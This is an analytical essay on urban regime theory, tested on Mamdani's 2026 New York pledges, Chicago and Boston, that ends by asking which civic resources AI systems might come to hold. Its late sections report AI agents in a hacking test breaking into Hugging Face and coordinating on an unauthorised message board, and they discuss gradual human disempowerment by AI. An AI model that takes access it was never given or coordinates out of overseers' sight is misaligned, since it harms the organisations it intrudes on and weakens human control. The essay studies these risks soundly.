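The Spanish result makes sense if Spain's national government supplies part of what investors supply in an American city. The result would then be consistent with Stone's account of what resources an agenda needs, and would show that who holds them varies by country. But Bua and Ryan use a coalition's consolidation at elections as a stand-in for regime change, and much of Stone's theory depends on distinguishing the two. A left-wing party can keep its electoral coalition and win re-election without having built the homes it promised.

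### Whom secure coalitions reward

Trounstine's study asks what coalitions do once their hold on office is safe. She looked at nine large American cities where one organisation controlled nominations and election results for at least a decade. Five had party machines, including New Haven and Chicago, and four had business-minded reform groups, including San Jose and Dallas. Trounstine found that machines and reformers behaved alike, although historians usually treat them as opposites.

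During these periods of dominance, the winner's margin grew by nearly eight percentage points, and turnout among eligible voters fell by about six. Financial data for these and several other cities between 1940 and 1975 show that governments spent an extra 2.4 per cent of the budget on roads and highways, which developers and business wanted, in dominant periods compared with competitive ones. Spending that their core voters wanted rose by 3.3 per cent of the budget, and went to municipal payrolls in machine cities and sanitation in reform cities. Spending on health and welfare fell by 6.4 per cent of the budget.

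Trounstine warns that the health and welfare result is fragile. When she corrects for the similarity between one year's budget and the next, the drop shrinks to about 3 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. The spending categories are also rough, since everyone uses roads. Her descriptions of individual cities make the pattern more convincing. In San Jose, officials planned sewer lines by sticking pins in a map wherever a developer had asked for a connection. The city built four libraries between 1944 and 1962, all in the two wealthy white neighbourhoods its reform politicians came from.

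This supports Stone's distinction between the people who elect a government and the people who govern with it. The coalitions kept serving the business interests they needed and their most reliable voters, but stopped serving the rest of their supporters. The record also qualifies the slogan that votes count but resources decide. Black and Latino voters in these cities had obtained a share of jobs and services in more competitive periods, when politicians needed them to win, and their votes mattered less once elections stopped being close.

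For the matching condition, Trounstine's study mainly suggests a rival explanation. Stone argues that opportunity regimes are rare because the resources they need are hard to assemble. The coalitions Trounstine studied had secure control of government, good relations with business and decades to work with, and they used these advantages to do less for poorer residents. Stone could fairly answer that they still lacked those residents' confidence and participation. But the coalitions hardly tried to win either, and in cities like these a lack of resources can't be the whole reason the agenda never got started.

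### Pressure from outside the city

Jonathan Davies, who found that business played a mostly symbolic part in British urban partnerships, raised a different objection in 2002. Regime theorists take a privately owned economy as given and study how officials and owners cooperate within it. Davies argued that their theory therefore can't explain economic pressure itself, or why it keeps pushing city governments towards business. In his view, Stone underestimated the pressure any city coalition faces when he hoped that a better coalition might make a city fairer.

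Stone gives a partial answer in his essay on Atlanta. He observes that progressive politics rose markedly in New York, New Haven, Seattle, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and Phoenix, but not in Atlanta. All of these cities face the same global economy, so economic pressure can't explain why they differ. Davies could reply that he wants to explain what they have in common, such as steep inequality. Stone doesn't deny that inequality is steep. He says that Atlanta's gap between rich and poor is among the widest in the country and has persisted through every change in its government. The two mostly explain different things, though Davies is right that a mayor who reads only Stone may blame the coalition for results that no coalition could have changed.

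Economic pressure also changes over time, but Stone built his theory on one period. Pierre (2014) argues in *Can Urban Regimes Travel in Time and Space?* that regime theory draws on the way American governments and companies behaved in the industrial era. Stone now largely agrees, and in his essay he compares Atlanta then and now. Rich's department store was once the force behind the city's transit system and development in the lower part of downtown. Georgia State University now drives building in much the same area, and business leaders either have given up on the transit system or have too little influence to get state money for it.

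Stone has given up on stable governing coalitions. He proposes replacing the urban regime with a broader "political order" that includes several levels of government, and comparing one period with another. In *Urban Regime Theory and the Problem of Change*, Rast (2015) describes this as a shift from explaining stability to explaining change, and broadly agrees with it.

Stone keeps the matching condition but gives up the coalition, and with it the condition's original justification. Without a lasting coalition or a main agenda, there are no partners who might leave when the agenda fails. The remaining, plainer claim is that an individual policy won't happen unless somebody supplies what it requires. This is less interesting as a theory of who governs, but it is easier to check, because a city has at most one regime and hundreds of policies.

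Stone and his colleagues concluded from research on several North American cities that efforts on behalf of poorer neighbourhoods advance best when they have some capacity for research and either a base in an institution, such as a city department for neighbourhoods, or membership in a staffed alliance that works on many issues. Stone says most such efforts are too fragmented to gain much momentum.

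### Groups without elite partners

Jones-Correa and Wong base their case for politics without elite partners on groups working on housing in New York, labour rights in Los Angeles and education in Detroit. The cases above support their argument on several points. Property owners in Kalamazoo and neighbourhood groups in San Francisco beat coalitions with far more money, and renters in Santa Monica wrote their own law. Such organisations can block a programme and secure the adoption of rules that a government can enforce by itself.

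Protest movements have a harder time when their goal is something only others can provide, such as jobs with private employers. Stone wrote in 2009 that protest movements are not endpoints in political change, and Baltimore illustrates the point. BUILD could organise thousands of residents without the business association, but it couldn't offer them work at companies it didn't run. So the objection is strongest for goals that need only a rule or a veto, and there are more of these than Stone's four types suggest.

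### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start with attempted programmes rather than regimes. Researchers would collect every major programme that mayors in a sample of cities announced over some period, including those that were quietly abandoned. They would classify each by its governing task and list the resources it needed, using only documents from before the outcome was known. Other researchers would separately record who held each resource at the start and whether the holders had committed it. They would also record whether a holder declined to help or fought the programme, which is unclear in the Atlanta housing case.

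The test would also need a definition of success, preferably the city's own. Atlanta's mayor set a number of homes and a deadline, so success there can be judged by counting the homes built by then. If programmes that lacked a listed resource met their targets about as often as those that had everything, that would cast serious doubt on the matching condition. Testing Stone's ranking would require a separate count of the kinds of resource that successful programmes of each type had used. Rent control and the Baltimore wage law suggest that some of the harder goals would need fewer kinds of resource than he thought.

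Sudden changes in resources would provide even better evidence, especially when they came from outside the city. Court decisions ended the white primary, federal renewal money arrived and was later withdrawn, and California passed a law on rents in 1995. Each changed what local coalitions had to work with, for reasons that had little to do with the coalitions' skill or popularity. Researchers could compare what the same cities attempted and completed before and after each change. To study opportunity agendas, they would have to look at single programmes, such as the scheme for Baltimore's graduates, and count the jobs employers offered and the pupils who took them.

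## A worked example: New York, Chicago and Boston in 2025 and 2026

Zohran Mamdani's first year as mayor of New York allows a small version of such a test. Mamdani, a democratic socialist, took office on 1 January 2026 after campaigning on free child care, a rent freeze and free buses. Two days earlier, CNN published Pazmino's *A look at Zohran Mamdani's policy ideas* (2025), which described what his main pledges would require and whose agreement he would need, so the list of resources does not have to be drawn up with hindsight. Brandon Johnson in Chicago and Michelle Wu in Boston had made similar promises but worked with different partners.

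### What each pledge needed

Mamdani promised free care for every child from six weeks to five years old. Pazmino put the cost at about $6 billion a year, including expanding the city's existing classes for three- and four-year-olds (3-K and pre-K) and paying staff more. Mamdani planned to raise the money by taxing wealthy residents and corporations, but a mayor of New York can't change those taxes without the governor and the state legislature. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat seeking re-election in November 2026, opposed a higher income tax on the rich but left open a higher tax on companies. Besides money, the city needed classrooms, staff, private providers willing to take part, and parents who would apply.

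The rent freeze applied to about a million rent-stabilised apartments. A nine-member Rent Guidelines Board, whose members the mayor appoints, sets their rent increases each year. Pazmino warned that Eric Adams had filled four of the seats in his last days as mayor, which could delay a freeze by a year or more.

A rent freeze costs the city little because landlords bear the cost. Getlen (2026), in *Rent Guidelines Board Vote Sends New York's Landlords Into Uncharted Territory*, quotes a rent-regulation lawyer who says the board's formulas pointed to increases of 3.4 to 4.5 per cent on one-year leases. That is $34 to $45 a month on a rent of $1,000. If a million apartments were all on one-year leases, landlords would give up roughly $410 million to $540 million a year for every $1,000 of average monthly rent.

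If buses were free, somebody would have to replace the fare revenue every year. The buses belong to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which depends on the state. The city can paint bus lanes and change traffic signals, but it can't abolish the fare.

The table shows how matters stood in late November 2026.

| | Universal child care | Rent freeze | Free buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | About $6 billion for the full programme | Little for the city; landlords forgo the increase | All the fares that bus passengers now pay |
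| Legal authority | The city runs the programme; the state controls the taxes meant to fund it | Rent Guidelines Board | MTA and the state |
| Who holds the money | Mainly the state | Landlords | The state and the MTA |
| Who joined | The governor, the city's schools department, child care providers | Tenant groups and most of the board | The governor, for faster buses only |
| Who refused or objected | The governor, on income tax | Landlord groups and two board members | The state, on funding |
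| Delivered | Just over 2,000 free places for two-year-olds, with 10,000 more due in autumn 2027 | No increase on leases starting between October 2026 and September 2027 | No free buses; a plan for faster ones |
| Closest type, by task | Development, though its aim is opportunity | Middle-class progressive | Maintenance, with a very large subsidy |

### The rent freeze

Mamdani got control of the board sooner than Pazmino expected, because several members resigned. In February he appointed six of the nine, including a new chair, Chantella Mitchell. On 25 June the board voted 7 to 1 for a freeze on both one-year and two-year leases. According to Truthout's *Mamdani's Rent Board Votes to Freeze Rent* (2026), the board had never before frozen two-year leases, and had allowed rises of 3 and 4.5 per cent the previous year.

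The board's own research found that landlords' costs had risen 5.3 per cent in a year, about twice the rate of inflation. Christina Smyth, who represented landlords, resigned hours before the vote and called the process "theater". Our Town Downtown's *RGB Approves Two-Year Rent Freeze, Delivers on Mamdani Promise* (2026) also gives the majority's reasons. Mitchell thought that most owners could absorb the higher costs, though she conceded that a small group was in severe trouble. Maksim Wynn, another landlord representative, voted with her, arguing that raising the legal rent in the buildings with the worst finances might reduce income.

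Landlords sued over the rent freeze and lost. Bloomberg's *Judge Clears New York City Rent Freeze Backed by Mayor Mamdani* reports that in November Judge Brendan Lantry upheld the freeze because the landlords hadn't shown that Mamdani dictated the result. He nevertheless called the mayor's campaign promises "reckless and irresponsible" because only the board can set these rents. *Judge Who Saved Mamdani's Rent Freeze Rebukes 'Reckless' Campaign Promise* (Frank, 2026) adds that the judge thought a mayor was entitled to appoint people who shared his views. The power to appoint was therefore enough to secure the freeze, and Mamdani didn't need landlords' consent to use it.

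The rent freeze is a form of regulation, so it belongs with the progressive agendas. But like Santa Monica's rent control, it covers existing buildings, so officials didn't have to bargain with developers.

### Child care

On Mamdani's eighth day in office, he and Hochul announced 2-K, a state-funded programme of free places for two-year-olds. Fox 5 NY's *Mamdani and Hochul launch first phase of free 2-K in NYC* reports that $73 million of a $1.2 billion state commitment would create the first 2,000 places, or $36,500 each. The city opened them in September, after more than 5,700 families had applied. In October, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani and Hochul Bring 2-K to All of the Bronx* (2026) announced 10,000 more places for autumn 2027, spread over 22 of the city's 32 school districts.

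This was a good deal less than the pledge. The state expects its spending on 2-K to reach $425 million in 2027, about 7 per cent of the $6 billion that Pazmino gives for the full programme. That is about $35,000 a place, so the cost per place has hardly fallen since the first year as the programme has grown. Mamdani didn't get the income tax that was supposed to pay for the programme.

Hochul had her own reasons to help. *Governor Hochul and Mayor Mamdani Extend 2-K Offers* (2026), published by her office, records her telling families in August, less than three months before her election, that the offers would change their lives, and praising the mayor for turning the idea into a programme so quickly. This looks like a resource exchange. Hochul supplied money that Mamdani couldn't raise, and he supplied a popular cause and a city administration able to open the classrooms. Neither described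 it as a trade, so the motives are partly an inference, although Pazmino had noted beforehand that Hochul was under pressure to deliver an affordability win of her own.

New York's child care expansion was closer to a development agenda than to Stone's opportunity agenda, although child care seems to fit the opportunity agenda's goal of better education. The city avoided the deadlock that makes that agenda so hard because parents needed no persuading. Nearly three families applied for every place, because the benefit was immediate and large. CBS News' *NYC Mayor Mamdani expands 2-K program with 10,000 more seats* reports an expected saving of $26,000 a year per place. As with development, most of the work was coordination, in this case between the governor, the schools department and providers. Officials could also hand out places district by district, which gave them the kind of quick, divisible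 benefit that development offers politicians.

The full pledge would be harder to fulfill. At early hearings, City Council members asked where the staff and classrooms would come from, given the low wages in child care. Two thousand places put little strain on either, but care for every child under six would need thousands of new workers. The money is also temporary. The state has said it will pay for the first two years, and the 2027 expansion falls in the second.

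Temporary funding sometimes lasts. Clavel and Goldsmith expected the state's 2014 grant for preschool places to be temporary too, but twelve years later the city offered places to nearly 100,000 three- and four-year-olds, according to CBS News' *With nearly 100,000 3-K and Pre-K offers this year*. Once parents rely on a service, whoever funds it will find it harder to withdraw the money, which gives the city some bargaining power it lacked at the start.

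### Free buses

Abolishing a fare is administratively easy because passengers don't have to do anything and no new organisation is needed. By Stone's ranking of tasks, it should have been the easiest pledge to keep, but it was the one that failed. In April Mamdani told a rally that he was "delivering the fast" and would keep working with Albany, the state capital, "to deliver the free". Associated Press' *At 100 days rally, Mamdani celebrates and charts a course* (2026) noted that it was unclear how he would make buses free. By July the New York magazine City & State had published Mann and Krichevsky's *Mamdani's push for free buses takes a back seat to faster ones* (2026).

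HeadTopics' *Mamdani e l'affordability a New York* (2026), an Italian news article on an aggregator site and a weaker source than the others, reports that in November the state hadn't provided the money and the fare was still three dollars. Hochul and Mamdani had agreed on a five-year plan to speed up buses on fifty routes. The city had also paid to expand Fair Fares, which halves the fare for people on low incomes, but only 40 per cent of those eligible had enrolled by September.

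The low enrolment suggests that half-price fares and free buses differ in more than cost. The half-price scheme costs less, and the city can afford it, but it depends on hundreds of thousands of people hearing about it and filling in a form. Free buses would replace that participation, a widely held resource, with money the city doesn't have.

### Money and authority above the city

Two of the three pledges depended on Albany, and so did a fourth, to build 200,000 affordable homes. According to Monocle's *After 100 days of Zohran Mamdani's New York*, the housing plan would require the city to borrow an extra $70 billion over a decade, which would exceed its legal debt limit unless the governor and legislature raised it. Regime studies usually look for partners among local businesses and civic groups, but *Race and State in the Urban Regime*, a study of Newark, New Jersey, argues that state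 governments should be counted as part of the regime too.

The study compares periods of cohesive state–local regimes, when a governor's interests align with those of the city's residents and leaders, with "disjointed" periods, when they don't. Newark suits this comparison because Sharpe James was mayor from 1986 to 2006 while governors changed. New Jersey's courts had ordered the state to send more money to poor school districts. Legislators from wealthier areas resented the cost and insisted on close monitoring of the schools, and in 1988 the state gave itself the power to take over districts that performed badly.

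James Florio, a Democrat who had relied on urban votes, became governor after the 1989 election and suspended the monitoring. In 1992 Newark's voters approved a school budget of $523 million, of which the state paid nearly three-quarters. The next governor, the Republican Christine Todd Whitman, won with suburban support and didn't need Newark's votes. In July 1995 the state took over the city's schools, removed the superintendent, abolished the elected school board and began to lay off more than 600 staff, most of them Newark residents. Under Jim McGreevy, a Democrat whom James had backed early, the state let the community and a new elected board choose the superintendent. The graduation rate rose from 49 to 72 per cent between 2002 and 2008, though a single city's record can't show how much the friendlier relationship with the state contributed.

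Newark got its money and lost control of its schools largely because of statewide elections. The money also came with supervision. According to the study, poorer districts won school funding lawsuits in 18 states between 1980 and 2000, and 14 of those states passed laws allowing state takeovers of local districts.

Party affiliation doesn't determine whether a regime is cohesive. Chris Christie, a Republican governor, worked closely with Newark's Democratic mayor, Cory Booker, on school reforms that the elected school board and many residents opposed. Residents may be left out even when a governor and a mayor agree.

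New York in 2026 resembles Newark under Florio because both had a Democratic governor who needed the city's votes. But Hochul backed child care and refused the income tax in the same year, and she agreed to faster buses without funding free ones. A researcher therefore has to assess each policy separately rather than call the whole relationship cohesive. Hochul has also now won her election, so she needs the mayor less urgently than when she made the first promise.

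### Johnson's Chicago and Wu's Boston

The fullest comparison of Wu and Johnson is Vital City's *Which Way Mamdani?*, an opinion essay written before Mamdani had a record to judge. It is clearly more favorable to Wu and is harsh on Johnson.

Johnson, a former organiser for the teachers' union, became mayor of Chicago in 2023. He had promised more city spending and higher taxes on the wealthy, who he said should "put more skin in the game". The city already had a serious budget problem, and watchdogs such as the Civic Federation urged him to restrain spending before seeking new taxes. He largely ignored them. Business wouldn't volunteer the resources he wanted, and the public wasn't keen to help him extract them, since half of Chicago's voters named taxes as a top concern.

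According to the essay, Johnson relied mainly on the unions and activist groups that had helped elect him. In Stone's terms, he tried to use an electoral coalition as a governing coalition. When the head of the school system refused to take out a $300 million high-interest loan to meet the union's contract demands, Johnson ordered the school board to dismiss him and later appointed a board of allies. This gave Johnson more authority over the schools but not the money. Even friendly observers said he had hired too few experienced managers, and Stone lists expertise among the resources needed for every agenda above maintenance. Johnson's approval rating fell to between 14 and 25 per cent.

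Johnson did succeed in some things. Chicago abolished the lower minimum wage for tipped workers and required employers to give ten days of paid leave. The city could impose both rules on its own authority, as Baltimore did with its wage law. Harold Washington's council had denied him much of the city's legal power, but Johnson evidently had enough of it for these two measures.

Wu served on Boston's city council before she won the mayor's office in 2021 on a platform of fare-free transit, rent control and climate action. She gave the teachers a pay rise but resisted some of their union's other demands, refused municipal workers larger pensions, and got the police union to accept changes to its disciplinary system. She increased spending on pre-K and affordable housing, and scaled back her plans for policing and free transit. In 2025 she won re-election unopposed.

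Wu's critics on the left say she gave up her promised transformation. According to the essay, they have a point, since most residents the Boston Globe interviewed hadn't noticed much change. Boston has built affordable housing at the fastest rate since the 1990s, but total housing construction has fallen. Wu's coalition is viable in Stone's sense, partly because she cut her agenda to fit what her partners and budget could support. Johnson kept his larger agenda but didn't find the resources for it.

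Partners don't explain all of the difference. Chicago is more than three times the size of Boston, its debt crisis began before Johnson took office, and he faced a sudden influx of migrants and a better-organised opposition. Wu might have done badly there too. Free transit is a more informative case, because neither Wu's careful management in Boston nor Mamdani's popularity in New York produced it.

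### What would count against Stone

Before Mamdani took office, an observer could have ranked his pledges by how many of the needed resources he held or could expect. He could appoint the rent board, he had a governor who was interested in child care but not in his proposed taxes, and he had neither the authority nor the money for free buses. The results followed the same order, with the rent pledge delivered completely, child care in part and free buses not at all. Popularity can't explain the differences, since the mayor and his voters were the same for all three.

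This is decent evidence for the matching condition, but a lawyer could have made much the same prediction from the city charter. The pledges that the mayor had a direct legal route to carrying out went ahead, and the one without such a route stalled. Regime theory adds much only on child care, because no law obliged Hochul to pay and the deal depended on what she and the mayor could do for each other.

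The case counts against parts of Stone's ranking. The rent freeze went through despite objections from the industry that would supply the private investment on his progressive list. The bus pledge fits the ranking badly for the opposite reason, since it was a simple task that failed for lack of money. Stone's types measure how hard it is to bring people together, so they are little help in explaining a programme that needs a great deal of money but hardly any cooperation.

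The agenda may still turn out to need landlords' investment. James Whelan, president of the Real Estate Board of New York, predicted that the freeze would reduce spending on repairs and speed up the decay of the housing stock. If he is right, private investment belongs on Stone's list of necessary resources, and the effects of losing it will take a few years to appear. The city is preparing an insurance programme to lower costs for owners of stabilised buildings, which suggests that officials take the possibility seriously. If repairs continue at the usual rate through several freezes, that would be good evidence that Stone's list is too long.

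Child care offers a cleaner test because the required resources can be listed before the result is known. To open 12,000 places in autumn 2027, the city needs the state's $425 million, enough rooms, enough workers at the wages on offer, and providers that can stay open. Some providers may not, since HeadTopics mentions late payments that left some centres needing emergency loans. If the city opens all 12,000 places without one of these resources, that resource wasn't necessary. If the city has them all and still fails, the result would be less damaging to Stone, who claims only that resources are necessary, but several such failures would make his condition a poor guide for a mayor.

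### Cost, design or the limits of city power

Critics of these mayors mostly blame the policies. Vital City points out that Chicago spends almost $750,000 to build an affordable home while Houston spends $358,000, and that Mamdani's promise to use only union labour would raise the cost of each of his homes from $500,000 to about $800,000. On this view, more money would mostly have been wasted. The same critics think a rent freeze harms the tenants it is meant to help, and the board's figures on rising costs give them some support. These objections would apply even if a mayor had every power he wanted.

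Supporters put more weight on the limits of the mayor's legal powers. The state government in Albany controls the city's taxes, debt limit and buses. An opinion piece, City Limits' *Meeting the Moment?* (2026), argues that he will have to challenge the city's wealthy stakeholders and the institutions they lead if he wants lasting change. In Chicago, the left-wing strategist Waleed Shahid blames a "sophisticated opposition network" for undermining Johnson's achievements. Stone would agree that such opponents matter, but he would add that defeating a bank politically doesn't give a mayor access to its money.

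The explanations fit different parts of the record. Limits on city power account for the bus fare better than bad management does, since Boston's better-managed government also retreated from free transit. High costs explain more of Chicago's housing record, because the city had money to spend but got few homes for it. Limited power and high costs are hard to separate in the case of universal child care, which is out of reach partly because it costs $6 billion a year and partly because the city can't levy the taxes to pay for it. If the state let New York set its own income tax, it would soon be clearer which mattered more. Mamdani might raise the tax and pay for the rest of the programme, or he might find that the voters and taxpayers who had blamed Albany for the delay were also unwilling to pay for it.

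## Which of these resources AI systems could come to hold

Mamdani's pledges depended on decisions by a rent board, a governor and a state transport authority, all of which were made by people. AI systems could come to make such decisions without owning anything, because ownership is only one way to hold a resource.

In the mildest case, which can be called AI supply, people own the resource and AI provides it. For example, a planning office that pays for an AI service to draft zoning plans gains expertise, but its officials still choose the aims and check the drafts.

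People can also own a resource while AI decides how to use it. Suppose a pension fund lets an AI system pick its investments, and its managers approve the picks without reading them. The fund still owns the money and could switch the system off. But a mayor who wanted the fund to invest in affordable housing would have nobody to persuade until the managers took the decision back.

An AI system controls a resource when it uses that resource without or against human direction. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents briefly had access that Hugging Face had never given them, though they owned nothing.

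To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask who could stop the system from using the resource tomorrow, and what the consequences would be. A system that only supplies drafts can gain discretion without a new contract if officials stop reading them.

### What the law allowed in 2026

No law in force at the end of November 2026 appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. In the United States, AI systems are not legal persons, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as the four states that have passed laws to keep it that way. Bills in other states are more detailed. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and is one of a group of bills that would also stop them from owning property or holding corporate office.

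These laws change little for now, since AI systems already had no such rights, but they do stop judges from granting them. They don't settle whether AI agents alone could run a company, which is a legal person.

In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create companies that AI agents could run and that could sign contracts and hold assets with no human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) calls such a company a non-human corporation. Even its most autonomous form would need a human legal representative, and a human founder with unlimited liability for the obligations the company takes on while it is being set up. Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI. This seems too strong, since iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone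 empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company, rather than the AI program, would own the assets.

The distinction may not matter much if only the program decides what the company does. That worry came up in the Senate in August, when the leader of the governing party's senators said the party would amend the bill to require identifiable people who answer for such companies. Congress had not passed the bill by 30 November. La Nación's *El Gobierno convocó a sesiones extraordinarias para diciembre* (2026) includes company law on the agenda for December's extra sessions, while Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) lists eleven items without naming it.

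A serious argument for some form of property ownership by AI systems is that an agent pursuing goals needs money and computing power, so a court that could take these away would have leverage over it. President Javier Milei says that a defined legal category would give regulators a named structure to deal with. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that removing the accountable human from a company's decisions creates the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. AI Frontiers adds that an agent with property rights might accumulate wealth or political power at everyone else's expense, though a powerful enough agent might do so without those rights.

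### How people could lose influence without losing ownership

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of ordinary decisions, without any AI system plotting to take over. This argument, the best-known one about AI and human influence, doesn't depend on AI owning anything.

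Kulveit and colleagues observe that social systems such as governments and markets give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees it. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers has reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it missing.

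If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has little force against an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend on what they want. AI would also follow existing bad incentives more effectively, for instance by making content more addictive. Each change makes the next more likely. A company that has grown rich by replacing workers can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes the state and public opinion less able to restrain it. Eventually, people could no longer direct resources in any meaningful way, and might struggle to secure even food and shelter.

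Competition drives each step, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, much as the pupils in the invented jobs scheme did, and this makes the machines more necessary.

If AI systems came to hold these resources, people would be due a smaller share of power under Crick's principle that groups should share power in proportion to their importance to the community. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as a partial precedent, because their governments depend less on citizens and can ignore them more easily. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This may be because established institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, or because its government still needs its taxpayers.

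Under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence. Suppose, for example, that people do 90 per cent of the spending in an economy, and businesses run by AI spend the other 10 per cent on their own operations. If the economy then grows tenfold while people's spending triples, people are three times as rich, but their share of spending drops to 27 per cent. They can buy far more manufactured goods, but the supply of land in a city centre is fixed. If buyers get that land in proportion to what they spend, people's share of it also drops to 27 per cent. In a harsher version, absolute disempowerment, rising land and energy prices put necessities out of reach.

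For culture, they draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

Governments could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think people would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes. This is a good argument against relying on payments alone. It is weaker against payments combined with secure voting rights, unless those rights also erode, and the claim that they would is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

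### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as passive and acted upon by technology. He discusses Kulveit and colleagues together with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who imagines many smaller AI harms accumulating until society collapses. In both accounts, he says, every feedback loop makes matters worse, so society slides "towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition".

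Jedlička has historical reasons to expect otherwise. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Expectations also change events. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may likewise organise long before it does. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity" because the anticipation of advanced AI would cause it, rather than AI itself. He warns that the opposition could turn into serious conflict.

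The criticism is right about tone but isn't quite fair on the substance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider states regulating markets and people trying to protect their influence, but they expect these efforts to fail or to shift the burden. So the disagreement is about how well resistance works. The American personhood bans and the amendment promised in Argentina show that legislators do react early, but to the idea of AI as an owner or a person, which is the most visible possibility. In the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems gain influence through the work they supply and the discretion they are given. A ban on AI property rights wouldn't stop a company from replacing its staff with AI or a council from approving whatever its software recommends.

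Kalamazoo is a better reason for hope, because property owners there blocked a programme with little more than a ballot. Such a veto works only while the law provides for it and officials respect the result. Legal authority is therefore the first resource to examine for a city.

### Authority and public money

AI can do much of the work that surrounds legal authority, but it can't formally exercise that authority. In New York's rent case, software could have analysed landlords' costs and drafted the order, but the freeze still needed votes from the mayor's appointees. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems were already drafting contracts and analysing legal documents by 2025. They also project that politicians will eventually rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. People would then hold authority in name, while software did most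 of the governing.

A researcher could look for signs that a city board has handed over its judgement to an AI system by counting how often the board departs from the system's recommendations. A board that never departs from them may have stopped judging for itself, though the recommendations may also be good. Asking members to explain a decision without the system's help would show which is more likely.

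Public money is similar because councils and legislatures still vote on the budgets. The larger question is where the money would come from. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to draw more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' work. There was little sign of this when they wrote, since workers' share of US output had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If it did happen, cities would probably lose power to higher levels of government. New York's mayor, for instance, would depend even more on the state government in Albany.

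### Investment and land

AI has already changed cities' circumstances through private investment, though so far the change is in what people invest in. According to a 2026 report by the technology site Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, much of it on computing for AI. That was up 77 per cent from $410 billion the year before, and is about 120 times the yearly cost of Mamdani's full child care pledge. The companies' executives decided on these plans, so the figures show that AI attracts capital but not that it controls any.

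The spending does change who matters to a government that wants growth. Argentina's government has a separate package of incentives for large data centres, aimed at the same investors as its company bill. A city that offers land and tax relief for a data centre is pursuing an ordinary development agenda, but its partners are a few very large firms with little need for any particular downtown, rather than the local banks and department stores that rebuilt Atlanta.

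AI discretion over investment exists on a small scale. Kulveit and colleagues mention automated trading, logistics and product recommendation, but say that individual human decisions still guide most economic activity. They expect the competitive pressure described above to lead firms to let AI choose suppliers, staff and investments. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the shift well. It would help to track, as they propose, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much those systems spend unsupervised.

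Land is harder for AI to acquire. Only people and organisations can own it, so AI would have to act through a company, and Argentina's bill would presumably let an automated company buy a site. The more immediate possibility is that firms outbid residents for data centre sites, with people making the decisions on both sides. Governments have unusual power over land because it can't be moved out of their jurisdiction. In Bern, public bodies own most of the land and can refuse to sell it to any bidder. The amount of land used for AI therefore depends heavily on whether people keep control of zoning and public property.

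### Expertise

Of these resources, AI is closest to supplying expertise outright. Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

The increase is striking, but the figure is Anthropic's own, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. People also supervised the work, so it lies somewhere between supply and discretion. A company that builds AI is an unusually favourable setting, because its staff know the tools and a computer can often check the results. A similar increase in a planning department is only a projection, because a zoning plan has to satisfy neighbours and judges, and its quality may not be clear for years.

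If AI did supply planning or legal expertise, more groups could obtain it. A small town that can't hire experts as Bern did, or a tenants' association without a lawyer among its members, might get some of that expertise from a subscription. But the supplier could raise the price, withdraw the service or limit what the system will help with, and a city that had let its own planners go would struggle to object or even to notice mistakes.

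### Organisation

The capacity to inform, mobilise and involve residents depends partly on relationships, which AI doesn't have, but AI does some of the tasks involved well. It can write and translate notices and answer questions at any hour, and political campaigns reportedly already use it to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. AI agents can evidently organise one another for a technical purpose without being told to. But a tenants' association is useful to a governing coalition because its members trust it and turn up, and AI agents cannot supply local residents to attend a hearing.

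The companies that run messaging services and social networks partly control this resource, since they decide which accounts can reach people. Stricter identity checks would limit what AI organisers can do and increase the companies' influence.

### Public support

The most careful evidence on any of these resources concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group instead chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

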